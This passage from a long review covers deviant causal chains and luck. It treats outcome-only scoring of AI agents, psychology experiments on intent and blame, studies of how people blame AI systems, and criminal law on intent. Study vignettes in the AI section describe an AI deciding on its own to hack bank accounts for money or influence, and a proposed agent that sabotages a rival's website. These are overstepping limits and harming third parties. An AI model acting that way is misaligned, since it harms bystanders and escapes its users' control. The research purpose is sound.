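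Checking the result also can't rule out deviance. In the failed-service case, requesting a page shows only that the service is running, so an attempt that crashed the monitor and triggered the safety routine would pass. An agent that keeps trying until the page loads has more chances to succeed by accident, and it will stop at the first success, however it came about.

### Scoring only the outcome

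Recent evaluations of AI agents have found correct results that followed faulty steps, but they don't measure luck in the sense used here. Sahoo and colleagues identified their "Lucky Passes" by how the agent had worked. An agent could have a high chance of success even if it retries blindly until its tests pass, or a low chance even if it works in an orderly way. To estimate that chance, they would have had to run the agent repeatedly on the same task and count the passes.

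ARC Prize's account of how Opus 4.7 won a level while misunderstanding its own clicks is also about the steps. But ARC Prize described that level as forgiving. If many sequences of clicks would have won it, the win may have been quite likely, and the case would belong with the frightened victim rather than the stampede. The model's failure on the next level is consistent with this, because that level was less forgiving of the same mistake.

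An evaluator who scores only the outcome of one run gives the same mark to all four kinds of success. The evaluator can tell them apart by repeating the run and comparing the agent's plan with the full records of what happened, but needs to do both. The table uses assumed rates of 95% for a likely success and 2% for an unlikely one.

| Kind of success | Score for one successful run | Expected passes in 100 repeated runs | Plan compared with the records |
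|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, planned route | Pass | About 95 | They match |
| Unlikely, planned route | Pass | About 2 | They match |
| Likely, deviant route | Pass | About 95 | They differ |
| Unlikely, deviant route | Pass | About 2 | They differ |

Running the agent on many different tasks is not a substitute for repeating the same task. An agent that passes 60 tasks out of 100 may be certain to pass those 60 and certain to fail the rest, or it may have a 60% chance of passing each task. Which tasks it passes is a matter of luck only in the second case.

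Repeated runs have to start from the same environment state as well as the same context. If the crashed monitor is still down, or the safety routine has already restored the settings, the next run is a different test. And 100 runs may not be enough to identify a rare success. If the true success rate is 2%, about 13% of evaluators would see no passes in 100 runs, and might wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't do the task.

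## Experiments on how people judge deviant success

Most of the verdicts on the climber, the gunman and the neurophysiologist's patient come from philosophers. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have told other people similar stories and asked them to rate what happened. The answers depend a good deal on the question. Someone who hears about the gunman and the pigs might blame him as much as they would any murderer, hesitate to say that he killed the victim, and deny that he did it intentionally.

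### Less blame for an unplanned route

In *Causal deviance and the attribution of moral responsibility*, Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom (2003) tested the assumption that people hold someone fully responsible when he intended an outcome and caused it, as the climber and the gunman did. In four studies, people gave less blame for bad outcomes and less praise for good ones when a story connected intention, cause and outcome in a deviant way rather than the usual one.

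In the fourth study, the researchers told people either to answer intuitively or to deliberate. The reduction in blame came from those who answered intuitively. This suggests that people may feel a murderer whose plan misfired is less guilty, but be unable to justify the feeling. Lower blame doesn't show whether people think he killed intentionally, however.

### A vase broken in five ways

Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, asked about intentional action directly, and tested how long a chain can get before people's answers change. They recruited 310 unpaid volunteers in the United States through the website Craigslist, and analysed the answers of the 306 who completed the survey. Each volunteer read one story. In half of the stories, Sam wants to upset his neighbour by breaking the neighbour's vase, a family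 heirloom. In the other half, Fred needs a vase to break so that he can win a game. Both men fire a rifle from 100 metres, neither is any good with one, and the shot goes wild. The vase then breaks in one of five ways:

1. The bullet bounces off a rock and hits the vase.
2. The bullet bounces off the rock into the tyre of a passing car. The car hits a post, the post breaks a branch off a tree, and the branch falls on the vase.
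3. The branch sets a log rolling instead. The log launches an old mousetrap, which startles a squirrel, and the squirrel knocks the vase over.
4. A dog chases the squirrel for several minutes, slips and knocks the vase over.
5. A boy chases the squirrel, loses sight of it and throws the vase after it in frustration.

The first four are consequential deviance. The fifth is heteromesial as well, because the boy breaks the vase by an act of his own.

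The volunteers rated, on a scale from 0 to 6, how much blame or credit the man deserved, whether it sounded right to say that he broke the vase, and whether it sounded right to say that he broke it intentionally. All three ratings fell as the chain grew, and blame and credit fell least. Sam's ratings were higher than Fred's on all three questions. The gap for "intentionally" was statistically reliable for the first four chains but not for the fifth, where Sam still got more blame than Fred got credit.

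The moral difference in intentionality may persist even after the boy appears. Only about 30 people read each version, and for the fifth chain the data are compatible with a rating for Sam anywhere from about 2.1 points higher than Fred's to 0.4 points lower, with a midpoint 0.9 points higher. Sousa and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the gap changed size from one chain to the next. The results do show that the gap persists in the chains with a car, a squirrel and a dog.

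The fifth chain also changes two things at once, since it is longer and includes a boy who acts by his own choice. Sousa and colleagues suspect that the boy matters more than the length, and that if he had come earlier, the gap might have disappeared even with a much shorter chain. They didn't test this, but some volunteers' comments fit it. One wrote that the man "caused the events, [but] he did not break the vase".

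On Davidson's view, the gunman killed his victim, but not intentionally. As a causal chain gets longer, people seem less willing to say that the agent performed the act at all. This gives them a separate reason to deny that he acted intentionally, since someone who didn't break a vase can't have broken it intentionally. A low rating for "intentionally" therefore doesn't show by itself that someone objects to the departure from the plan.

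Sousa and colleagues explain the moral difference by proposing that "intentionally" has two meanings. Under what they call the naïve concept, a person does something intentionally if he intended to do it and did it. The composite concept also requires that he did it by the steps he had planned. They think blame draws attention to the bad intention, so most people apply the naïve concept to Sam. Credit for winning a game depends more on how the player won, so more people apply the composite concept to Fred.

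Volunteers gave reasons of both kinds. One wrote about Sam, "He intended to break the vase and succeeded." Another wrote about Fred, "He didn't mean to break the vase with a ricochet." The second volunteer was clearly using plan-matching to judge the ricochet, the case that philosophers found hardest to decide.

The ratings fit this explanation too. Among people who gave similar answers about whether the man broke the vase, the immoral story raised the rating for "intentionally" by 0.85 points. Once the researchers also took blame and credit into account, the effect shrank to 0.24 points and was no longer significant. But everybody answered the question about blame or credit first, which could have influenced their later answers. The researchers chose this order so that people who condemned Sam could say so immediately instead of using "intentionally" to express it. The stories also differ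 in more than morality, since only Sam is "completely sure about his decision".

### A second person in the chain

The boy throws the vase for his own reasons, but in other experiments one person controls another, as when neuroscientists press a button to make Professor Plum kill. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments on causal chains of this kind in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*.

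In one story, a tourist wants to kill a man called Cedric, who is having breakfast outside a Manhattan skyscraper. The tourist drops a pill from the top of the building into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he jumps up on purpose, the table knocks Cedric over, and Cedric dies. In a comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes the businessman, and he jumps up to kill Cedric. In the first experiment, 480 people each read one version of one of six stories and rated both links in the chain for causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame.

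Murray and Lombrozo confirmed earlier findings that people hold a manipulated person less responsible. In later experiments, they varied what the manipulator foresaw, what he intended and how he influenced the other person. The largest reduction seemed to come from "bypassing", in which the manipulator changes the other person's desires or intentions directly instead of changing that person's surroundings and letting them respond. This fits the contrast between the neuroscientists' button and the news of a lost game that makes Plum selfish.

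Murray and Lombrozo also describe results relevant to Pereboom's claim that Plum would be excused just as much if a machine that arose by chance manipulated him instead of the neuroscientists. According to a 2013 study by Feltz, people think a brain tumour that "manipulates" someone reduces his responsibility less than an agent who manipulates him on purpose. Phillips and Shaw (2015) told people about workers who attack a village. People blamed the workers less when their government had manipulated them intentionally than when its influence was unintentional or took a deviant route.

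These ratings support Buckareff's view that a second agent makes a difference, but they don't show that Plum fails to decide. People can think someone made a decision and still excuse him for it.

### Judging people we dislike

The psychologist Mark Alicke has long argued that people often decide how much to blame an agent before they decide what he intended, though in all these studies they could have judged intention first. In his "culpable control" model, people react to a person's character, motives or the harm itself, want to blame him, and then interpret unclear evidence about intention, foresight or causation in ways that support the blame. *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame* (Rogers, Alicke and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies that tested the model on undergraduates.

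In the second study, 234 students read about Melissa, who is sitting in her car, enraged at her husband. She has never fired a gun, but she finds one in the glove compartment and fires it out of the window without aiming or checking whether it is loaded. The bullet hits her husband in the heart. In one version she has a history of abusing him, and in the other he has just beaten her. On 11-point scales, the students rated the abusive Melissa's killing as more intentional than the beaten Melissa's (7.69 against 6.31) and more blameworthy (8.96 against 6.88). They also thought the abusive Melissa had been more confident of killing him (5.07 against 4.35). Their ratings of how much she wanted to kill him did not differ reliably (6.96 against 6.54).

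The students saw roughly the same desire and the same wild shot, but called the abuser's shot more intentional. Melissa's success was lucky but probably not deviant, since she meant to kill her husband by shooting him and did.

In the third study, 299 students read about a pilot whom a hijacker forces at gunpoint to fly to Cuba, where the pilot has a mistress. In one version the pilot had already been planning to divert the plane there, in another he is secretly delighted, and in a third the story doesn't mention his attitude. The students' average ratings of how intentionally he flew to Cuba were 6.70, 5.30 and 3.91, respectively.

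In the usual philosophical sense, the pilot flies to Cuba intentionally in all three versions, because he knows where he is going and steers there. The low rating in the third version suggests that many students took "intentionally" to mean something like "willingly". The version with a previous plan isn't a deviant causal chain, because in the story the threat causes the flight and the pilot's plan plays no part in it. The flight matches his plan by coincidence, as in the case of the patient whose knee jerks just as he intends to kick the doctor.

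The first study, with 93 students, is even further from deviance in the sense used here. A different character named Melissa hears an intruder and fires at a window to scare him off. The bullet ricochets and misses the man, who turns out to be her neighbour, by less than an inch. Students rated her intent to injure him higher when the story described her as quarrelsome and inconsiderate than when it described him that way (4.69 against 3.20). They also thought she had come closer to killing him (9.53 against 8.00), although the bullet missed by the same distance in both versions.

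Rogers and colleagues call a chain deviant if it departs from what the actor expected or from what people normally expect, which includes accidents and near misses. In philosophers' use of the term, a deviant causal chain must lead to an intended result, but Melissa didn't intend to injure anyone, and nobody got hurt. The researchers regret labelling the scale from "completely unintentional" to "completely intentional" when there was no injury for those words to describe.

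Their statistical models support the order they propose, from character to blame, then to foresight, perceived confidence or causal role, and then to intent. But the students gave all these ratings together, and the researchers didn't manipulate blame separately, so people might instead have judged intent first and blamed accordingly. The estimated effect along the full path was small in the first two studies, at 0.106 and 0.075.

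Rogers and colleagues point out that a person's past behaviour can be good evidence of what he means to do now, so using character to judge intent isn't always a mistake. They think their own stories are more troubling, because being a bad neighbour is weak evidence that Melissa meant to hit anyone.

### The marksman and his aunt

The best-known experiments on lucky success use the novice marksman whose hand slips on the barrel. In the survey Cova reports, only 28% of people said he hit the bullseye intentionally. In a companion story that the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, Jake wants to inherit his aunt's money, so he aims at her through the window. His hand slips and the shot goes wild, but it hits her in the heart. People still said he killed her intentionally.

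Quillien repeated the experiment with 198 people who each read all four stories, with a skilled or an unskilled man shooting at a target in a contest or at his aunt. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for "intentionally" was 6.65 for the skilled man and 5.19 for the unskilled one, and 6.51 for the killing and 5.34 for the contest. Skill made much more difference in the contest than in the killing. Ratings of the first story each person read showed the same pattern, so it didn't depend on people comparing the versions.

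Guglielmo and Malle's *Enough skill to kill* (2010) offered an explanation that doesn't give morality a special role. Jake kills his aunt by pressing a trigger, which even a novice has enough skill to do. In the first three of their five studies, far fewer people called the killing intentional when he pressed the trigger unskilfully or didn't press it at all. In the other two, people considered a bullseye harder to hit than a person and were less ready to call difficult feats intentional. When the difficulty was the same, skill mattered as much for immoral acts as for neutral ones.

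Quillien's results give this some support. People also thought the man who shot at his aunt knew better how to do what he did than the man who shot at a target. Quillien grants that this might be because a body is easier to hit, but it might also be because moral disapproval influences many kinds of judgement.

The marksman story also mixes luck with deviance. Sousa and colleagues report that most people who denied that the novice hit the bullseye intentionally gave the departure from his plan as their reason. One said that "he didn't mean to fire the gun at that point in time". This is an objection to basic deviance, so the 28% figure doesn't measure how people judge luck alone. A story about an ordinary marksman with bad aim and steady hands would be a better test.

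### Gumballs and buttons

Quillien describes several experiments, published in 2023 by Ericson, Denison, Turri and Friedman, in which a child wants a certain kind of gumball, uses a machine that dispenses gumballs at random, and gets the kind they wanted. The child's success involves neither a slip nor skill.

- **Better odds.** People were more likely to say that a child got a pink gumball intentionally when more of the gumballs in the machine were pink.
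- **A choice of machines.** Billy has one machine, which holds mostly pink gumballs. Suzy can choose between that machine and one with mostly grey gumballs, and picks the first. Both get a pink one. People were more likely to say that Suzy did so intentionally, although her odds were the same as Billy's.
- **False confidence.** A girl believes that a machine holds mostly tasty gumballs. It actually holds mostly nasty ones, but she gets a tasty one. Most people denied that she got it intentionally.

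In the last experiment, people's judgments depended on the real probability, not on the girl's belief about it. A case invented by Mele and Fiery Cushman gave a similar result. Earl, a bowler, thinks the pins in front of him are made of stone and expects to fail, but they are normal pins and he knocks them down easily. Most people said he did it intentionally.

But the real probability of success doesn't always determine whether people judge an act intentional. In a story by Pavese and Henne, a game-show contestant needs one particular door out of ten to open, and presses a button without knowing that it always opens that door. People denied that she opened the door intentionally, although she couldn't have failed.

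Quillien explains these answers as he explains Kraemer's puzzle, by whether the agent's desire was a strong cause of the outcome. A cause is strong if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it, and if it would still have led to the outcome had the circumstances been slightly different. On this account, Suzy and Billy differ because Suzy would have used the other machine if she had wanted a grey gumball, whereas Billy would still have used the same machine and probably got a pink one anyway. Quillien's explanation for the fixed button, which he calls speculative, is that people imagine the game as it should work, with a random door.

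He tested the idea with a machine that has two buttons. "G" takes a gumball at random from a container of mostly green ones, and "P" from a container of mostly purple ones. Occasionally the machine mixes up the containers. Liz wants a green gumball, presses "G" and gets one. In some versions she knows what the buttons do, and in others she picks a button at random. The machine either works normally or takes the green gumball from the mostly purple container. Each participant read all four versions and rated them from 1 to 7.

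| Version | "She got a green gumball intentionally" | "She got it because she wanted to" |
|---|---|---|
| Liz knows what the buttons do | 4.88 | 4.50 |
| Liz picks a button at random | 2.91 | 2.96 |
| The machine works normally | 4.65 | 4.25 |
| The machine uses the wrong container | 3.14 | 3.21 |

Both ratings depended more on the machine when Liz knew what the buttons did, as Quillien had predicted. If she picks a button at random, her desire doesn't lead her to the right one, so it hardly matters how well the button works. Ratings of whether Liz knew how to get a green gumball didn't depend on the machine. Quillien excluded 56 people for misunderstanding the instructions, which left 142 in the analysis.

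The mix-up is closer to deviance than to luck as defined here. When a knowledgeable Liz presses "G", she is likely to succeed because the machine usually works, but she then succeeds by a route she didn't expect. The mix-up also makes a green gumball unlikely once it happens, so the experiment can't show whether people object to the unexpected route or to the poor odds. A version in which the wrong container also held mostly green gumballs would separate the two. It would resemble the case of the man who dies of fright before the knife arrives, where success was likely but didn't come by the planned route.

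Quillien also measured the judgements behind Kraemer's puzzle. He gave each of 673 people one of two stories. In one, a new version of Joan's story, she pulls a lever that fires an arrow down one of ten paths at random, and the arrow kills Bill. In the other, Sally wins a car if a machine draws a green ball from a container of mostly purple ones. Each person rated either the end (killing Bill or winning the car) or the means (the arrow taking path eight or the machine drawing a green ball).

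| Rating from 1 to 7 | Joan: end | Joan: means | Sally: end | Sally: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did it intentionally | 6.01 | 2.62 | 2.70 | 2.20 |
| It happened because she wanted it | 5.39 | 2.68 | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| She knows how to do it | 5.01 | 2.13 | 4.36 | 2.88 |

People rated the killing as highly intentional even though Joan's plan had a one in ten chance of working. Few of them seem to require a reliable method for an act to be intentional, at least when the act is a murder.

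The ratings in the table also count against Pavese and Henne's view that intentional action goes with knowing how. People gave Sally a middling rating for knowing how to win the car but a low one for winning it intentionally. They also rated her as winning the car slightly more intentionally than she got the green ball, but did not think her desire was any more of a cause, which is a problem for Quillien's own account.

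### Four explanations compared

Four explanations have emerged from these experiments, each with some results in its favour.

| Explanation | People call a result intentional when | Results that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | the agent intended it and did it; on the stricter concept, he must also have followed his plan | Volunteers' comments about the vase |
| Blame first | they want to blame the agent for it | The abusive and the abused Melissa |
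| Skill in the basic action | the agent had enough skill for the basic action that led to it | Fewer "intentional" answers when the killer presses the trigger badly |
| Desire and outcome | the agent's desire was a strong cause of it | Liz's gumball machine |

The gumball case is hard to explain with only two concepts. Billy and Suzy both get what they intended by using the machine as planned, so neither concept distinguishes them, yet people rate Suzy higher. A defender could add a third concept that requires control, as Cova and his colleagues did when they distinguished wanting an outcome from having control over it. Quillien objects that theories of this kind need to explain when each meaning comes to mind.

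Sousa and colleagues do have an answer for some cases. In a 2013 experiment by Falkenstien, people thought about either why the marksman fired or how he succeeded before they rated his shot. This changed their ratings for the contest but not for the murder, as we would expect if both concepts compete in the contest but only the naïve one matters in the murder.

Blame can't be the whole explanation, because the gumball experiments give people nobody to blame and luck still lowers the ratings. Joan's case is also hard to explain by blame, since she is a murderer whichever question people answer, but they rated the killing 6.01 and the arrow's path only 2.62. A supporter of the blame explanation would have to argue that people want to blame her for the death but not for the path, which is plausible but needs separate support. Nadelhoffer's story of a man who stops a nuclear explosion by guessing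 a ten-digit password is another difficulty. People said he prevented the explosion intentionally, despite the enormous odds against him, and he deserves praise rather than blame. Quillien admits that current models of causal judgement don't easily explain this case either.

The vase experiment is the best evidence that skill doesn't explain all the results. Sam and Fred shoot at the same kind of object from the same distance, so the task is equally difficult for both, but people rated Sam's success as more intentional for at least the first four chains. Skill in the basic action also can't explain the results for Liz, since she presses the same button whether or not the machine then goes to the wrong container. Guglielmo and Malle may still be right that difficulty explains part of the difference between the aunt and bullseye cases.

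The link between desire and outcome accounts for the widest range of results. Across the 12 versions in Quillien's three studies, average ratings for "intentionally" had a correlation of 0.98 with those for "because she wanted to", compared with 0.82 for know-how and 0.88 for raising the probability of the outcome.

The match is so close that people might simply have taken the two questions to mean the same thing. Quillien replies that in earlier experiments the two sets of ratings differed where his theory predicted. The evidence is still mostly correlational. He estimates that causal judgements account for 64% of the effect of skill in the marksman stories and 49% of the effect of the mix-up in Liz's machine. Something else must explain the rest, unless the ratings are a noisy measure of what people think about causes.

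The strength of the link also can't explain basic deviance. Davidson's climber might be so prone to panic that his wish would have loosened his grip in almost any circumstances, which would make the wish a strong cause of his partner's fall. Quillien therefore suggests a second process, in which people compare what happened with how they expect desires to lead to actions. An involuntary twitch departs too far from that expectation. This proposal resembles Armstrong's appeal to a normal mechanism, and it faces the same objection from Keil, that the climber's nervousness is itself normal.

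## Experiments on blame when an AI is part of the chain

The agents in the earlier examples were all human. A few recent experiments address similar questions about AI systems. They vary who acts and who decides, but in each case either the act goes to plan or the harm is an accident.

### Who chooses the means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with paid British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly" and says nothing about crime. The AI considers its options, decides hacking bank accounts is best, and does so, costing a bank and its customers millions of dollars.

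The volunteers rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100. The AI got higher ratings for causing the losses (80 against 42), for blame (78 against 45) and for being able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38). The effect sizes, which measure each difference relative to how much people's answers vary, were between 0.66 and 0.78. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. Henry orders the AI to break into the bank's accounts, only asks for money, or merely mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. In the third version, the AI decides by itself that money would increase its influence.

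| Who decides | Henry: cause | AI: cause | Henry: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry chooses the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Henry chooses the goal, the AI the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The ratings changed a lot when the AI chose the means, with an effect size of 1.19 for Henry's causal rating and 0.66 for the AI's. They hardly changed further when the AI also chose the goal. Henry's blame rating in that version was still nearly 50, although he had only talked about his plans.

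The volunteers also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Henry and without the AI. When Henry ordered the hacking, the two estimates were almost the same (23 and 21), yet the volunteers rated Henry 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. So the gap can't come only from how much the outcome depended on each. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for whoever acted knowingly and without constraint, and that the volunteers saw the AI as a tool under Henry's control.

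A comparison with two human actors supports this. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, told 90 British people a story in which Adam instructs Ben to attack a woman and she dies of her injuries. Converted into shares of 100, their ratings for causing the death were 58 for Ben and 42 for Adam. Ben, who carried out the attack, was rated higher than Adam, whereas the AI that carried out Henry's order was rated lower than Henry. The comparison is only rough, because a killing is a different crime from a bank hack and the studies used different scales.

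None of Carro and Lagnado's stories contains a deviant chain. When Henry asks only for money, he leaves the method to the AI, as the lead agent left the repair to its sub-agent. He never intended the bank's losses, and the AI's hack works the way the AI chose.

### The same act by a human and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado then gave another 160 people a story with the roles swapped, in which an AI instructs Henry and Henry does the hacking. The table compares the causal ratings with those from the earlier stories.

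| Role | Human | AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 82 | 56 | 0.88 |
| Hacks the accounts on orders | 84 | 62 | 0.88 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 | 0.77 |
| Chooses hacking and does it | 93 | 80 | 0.73 |

People rated a human as more of a cause than an AI in every role, and the gaps in blame were 20 to 40 points. This is compatible with the first experiment, where the AI got higher ratings than Henry, because there the AI chose and committed the crime while Henry only made a vague request.

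The stories with swapped roles don't match the originals exactly. One story calls the AI "rogue", and in both swapped stories the AI wants money for its own political campaign, which some readers may not have taken seriously. Carro and Lagnado also recruited the two groups separately, and the groups' average ages were 38 and 45. These flaws make the size of the gaps uncertain, but they probably don't explain why all four gaps go in the same direction.

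### Developers and components

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one story, Henry orders the hacking, and the developer knew from testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, Henry only asks for money, and the developer skipped proper security tests.

When Henry ordered the hacking, people rated him 86 as a cause and the AI 54. When he only asked for money, they rated the AI 73 and Henry 38. They rated the developer as a strong cause in both stories, at 78 and 82, although it was far from the hack. In the second story, they also blamed the developer significantly more than the AI (82 against 68).

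Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence lowers ratings of the user but not of the AI. When Henry only asked for money, his causal rating was 51 without a developer in the story and 38 with one, and his blame rating fell from 50 to 36. The AI's ratings fell by 5 or 6 points, too little to be statistically reliable. However, Henry's ratings did not fall significantly more than the AI's for causation, blame or foresight. When he ordered the hacking, adding the developer made no reliable difference to his causal or blame ratings. The experiment gives decent evidence that a careless developer reduces the blame people assign to an innocent user, but weak evidence that the developer doesn't also reduce the blame they assign to the AI.

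The last experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When the AI had chosen to hack, people rated the tool as more of a cause than the model (78 against 69) and more to blame (79 against 70), though both differences were small (effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.30). When Henry had ordered the hacking, the ratings of the tool and the model didn't differ reliably.

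People gave more weight to the part that acted, but this may not bear on whether the harness belongs to the agent. The story says that the tool "autonomously" retrieved passwords and moved the money, so readers may have thought it made its own choices, which a harness that only runs the model's calls does not do.

### Whether people credit an AI with intent

Carro and Lagnado didn't ask whether the AI hacked the bank intentionally. In the first experiment, 26% of the volunteers' written explanations mentioned intent or foresight, and 20% mentioned autonomy, so some volunteers considered the question unprompted.

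Other work suggests that people attribute some intent to AI systems, but less than they attribute to humans. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities. They gave the AIs low to moderate ratings for mental agency and higher ratings for moral agency. People may therefore hold an AI to moral standards without thinking it has much of a mind.

*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) examined irony, which requires a speaker to mean something other than the literal words. When an AI's reply doesn't fit the conversation, a person can take it as a deliberate joke or an error. The researchers recorded how people classified such replies and measured a brain response associated with working out a non-literal meaning. The "partial" stance in the title means that people ascribe deliberate intent to an AI,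 but to a reduced degree.

A third approach uses the "Knobe effect", in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is beneficial. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who knows that a product will affect the environment but doesn't care. *You Did That on Purpose!* looked for the Knobe effect in judgements of a human, a humanoid robot and an android. Because a side effect isn't the agent's goal, these cases can't show how people judge an AI that reaches its goal by the wrong route.

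Blame for an AI doesn't require intent either. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in stories of accidental harm, such as a scam that used a cloned voice. Each person read two stories and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

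### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that compares deviant and normal causal chains for an AI actor. Such an experiment can use the failed-service case, changed so that the agent wants to take a service down instead of repairing it.

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to get her company's booking site to the top of the search results. The agent decides to take a rival's site offline by giving it a broken configuration file and restarting it. As in Carro and Lagnado's first story, the human sets an innocent goal and the AI chooses harmful means. The experiment would vary three things:

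- **The actor.** Either an AI agent or a human technician makes the decision and issues the commands.
- **The route.** In the planned version, the site loads the broken file and goes down. In the two deviant versions, an out-of-date path leads to a crashed monitor, as in the repair case, but the safety routine then shuts the site down. One deviant version says that a crash always has this effect, and the other says that it rarely does.
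- **The goal.** The site belongs either to a rival or to the manager's own company, which no longer needs it. The second version involves the same commands but harms nobody.

The two deviant versions separate the effect of an unexpected route from the effect of poor odds, which the experiment with Liz's gumball machine couldn't do. Using the same chain for both goals also avoids a problem with the stories about Sam and Fred, which differed in more than morality.

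Participants would say what they think the actor was trying to do, whether it took the site offline, and whether it did so intentionally. They would also rate how much blame the actor, the manager and the AI's developer each deserve. Each rating needs its own scale, because if the shares had to add up to 100, less blame for the AI would mean more for somebody else. The order of the questions should vary, since Sousa and colleagues always asked about blame or credit first.

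Experiments that compare blame for a human and an AI have to use the same wording for both. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* compared two descriptions of the same harmful health advice, one with the AI as the grammatical agent and one with it as an instrument. If one version of a story reads "the technician deleted the file" and the other reads "the file was deleted using the AI", a difference in blame could come from the actor or from the grammar.

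Carro and Lagnado calculated that a comparison of two groups needs 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. Testing whether the route matters more for the AI than for the technician means comparing two differences, which takes about twice as many people per group. With 12 versions and about 128 people in each, the experiment would need roughly 1,500 people.

### What each explanation predicts

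The four explanations of how people judge human actors lead to different predictions for this experiment. The predictions below are untested, and they assume that people accept that the AI meant to take the rival's site offline and that they blame it less than they would blame a technician for the same choice, as they did in the role-swap experiment.

| Explanation | Planned route | Crash always shuts the site down | Crash rarely shuts the site down |
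|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | AI and technician get similar ratings | Both ratings fall, the AI's further | Much the same as when the shutdown is certain |
| Blame first | AI gets a lower rating | The gap widens | The gap stays wide |
| Skill in the basic action | Similar ratings | Ratings stay high | Ratings stay high |
| Desire and outcome | Similar ratings | Ratings stay high | Both ratings fall |

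All the predictions are about how intentionally the actor took the rival's site offline.

If people have two concepts of intentional action, one that requires the outcome to follow the plan and one that doesn't, the actor satisfies both on the planned route but only the second after the crash. If blame makes people more likely to use the second concept, more of them should apply the first to the AI, which they blame less, and deny that it acted intentionally.

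If people assign blame before they judge intent, a technician's bad choice should make them more likely to see intent even when everything goes to plan. The gap should widen after the crash if, as Rogers and colleagues argue, deviant chains leave observers more room to interpret the evidence. When the goal is harmless, nobody is to blame, so under either explanation the difference between the AI and the technician should mostly disappear.

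If the ratings depend on skill in the basic action, the crash shouldn't lower them, because the actor issues exactly the command it means to issue. People might still treat the outdated path as incompetence and lower their ratings somewhat. On Quillien's account, the ratings should stay high when a crash always shuts the site down, because the desire reliably leads to the outcome despite the detour. When a crash rarely shuts the site down, the desire is only weakly linked to the outcome, and the ratings should fall.

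People who doubt that an AI can want anything might give it lower ratings on every route. Comparing the routes would still be informative, because that doubt should affect all three versions alike.

None of this covers basic deviance, which would need another version in which the AI quotes the command while still deciding whether to attack the rival's site, and the harness runs it. In the matching human case, a technician who is also undecided pastes the command into what he takes to be a notes window, but the window runs it. Quillien's explanation of involuntary twitches depends on what people expect. Most people know from their own experience how deciding differs from a slip of the hand, but have little idea how an AI gets from a decision to a command. They may therefore excuse the technician more readily than the AI, even though neither had decided to act.

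## Criminal law on intended harm that happens in an unplanned way

Psychologists can ask people to rate how intentionally someone killed, but a court has to choose between murder, attempted murder and some lesser crime.

### Guilty mind and guilty act

Most serious crimes combine a guilty act (*actus reus*) with a guilty mind (*mens rea*). In murder, the guilty act is causing another person's death, and the usual guilty mind is the intention to kill. The two have to coincide, so a man who decides to kill his uncle, drops the idea and a year later accidentally runs him over hasn't murdered him.

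Much of what follows uses the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Under the code, a person acts "purposely" towards a result when causing it is his "conscious object", and "intentionally" means the same thing. He acts knowingly if he is aware that the result is practically certain, recklessly if he consciously disregards a serious risk of it, and negligently if he should have been aware of the risk. Under the homicide sections, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, a purposeful or knowing killing is normally murder and a reckless one is normally manslaughter.

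None of these definitions mentions a plan. The gunman fired with the conscious object of killing his victim, and the shot led to the death. If the law required nothing more, he would be guilty of murder.

### The climber's involuntary movement

The nervous climber is harder to convict of anything. Under the code, a person is guilty of an offence only if his conduct includes a voluntary act or he fails to do something he is physically able to do. Voluntary acts do not include reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep, conduct under hypnosis, or any other movement that isn't "a product of the effort or determination of the actor".

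That phrase has the same gap as the simple causal theory. In the version where the climber decides to let go and the decision unnerves him, his determination produces the movement. The official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes describes voluntary movements as products of effort *and* determination, which fits the case better because he makes no effort. A court would probably compare his loosening grip to a spasm and acquit him of murder.

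Bernstein is uneasy about convicting the climber of attempted murder, because he took no conscious action to kill, but also about acquitting him, because he meant harm. She tentatively suggests voluntary manslaughter, but the code's voluntary-act requirement applies to that charge too. A prosecutor could point out that the climber climbed voluntarily, but he had no intention to kill when he set out, so the guilty mind and the guilty act wouldn't coincide.

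He might still be guilty by omission if he recovers his nerve while the rope is sliding through his hand and could easily grip it again, but lets it run. The code allows a conviction for this if the law gives him a duty to save his partner.

### When the result differs from the intended one

Section 2.03 of the code deals with causation. It first requires that the result would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. For crimes that require someone to cause a result purposely or knowingly, it adds a rule for results outside what he intended or expected. He hasn't committed the crime unless one of these exceptions applies:

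- **Different victim or lesser harm.** The result differs from the intended one only because a different person or different property suffers, or because he intended a more serious harm than he caused.
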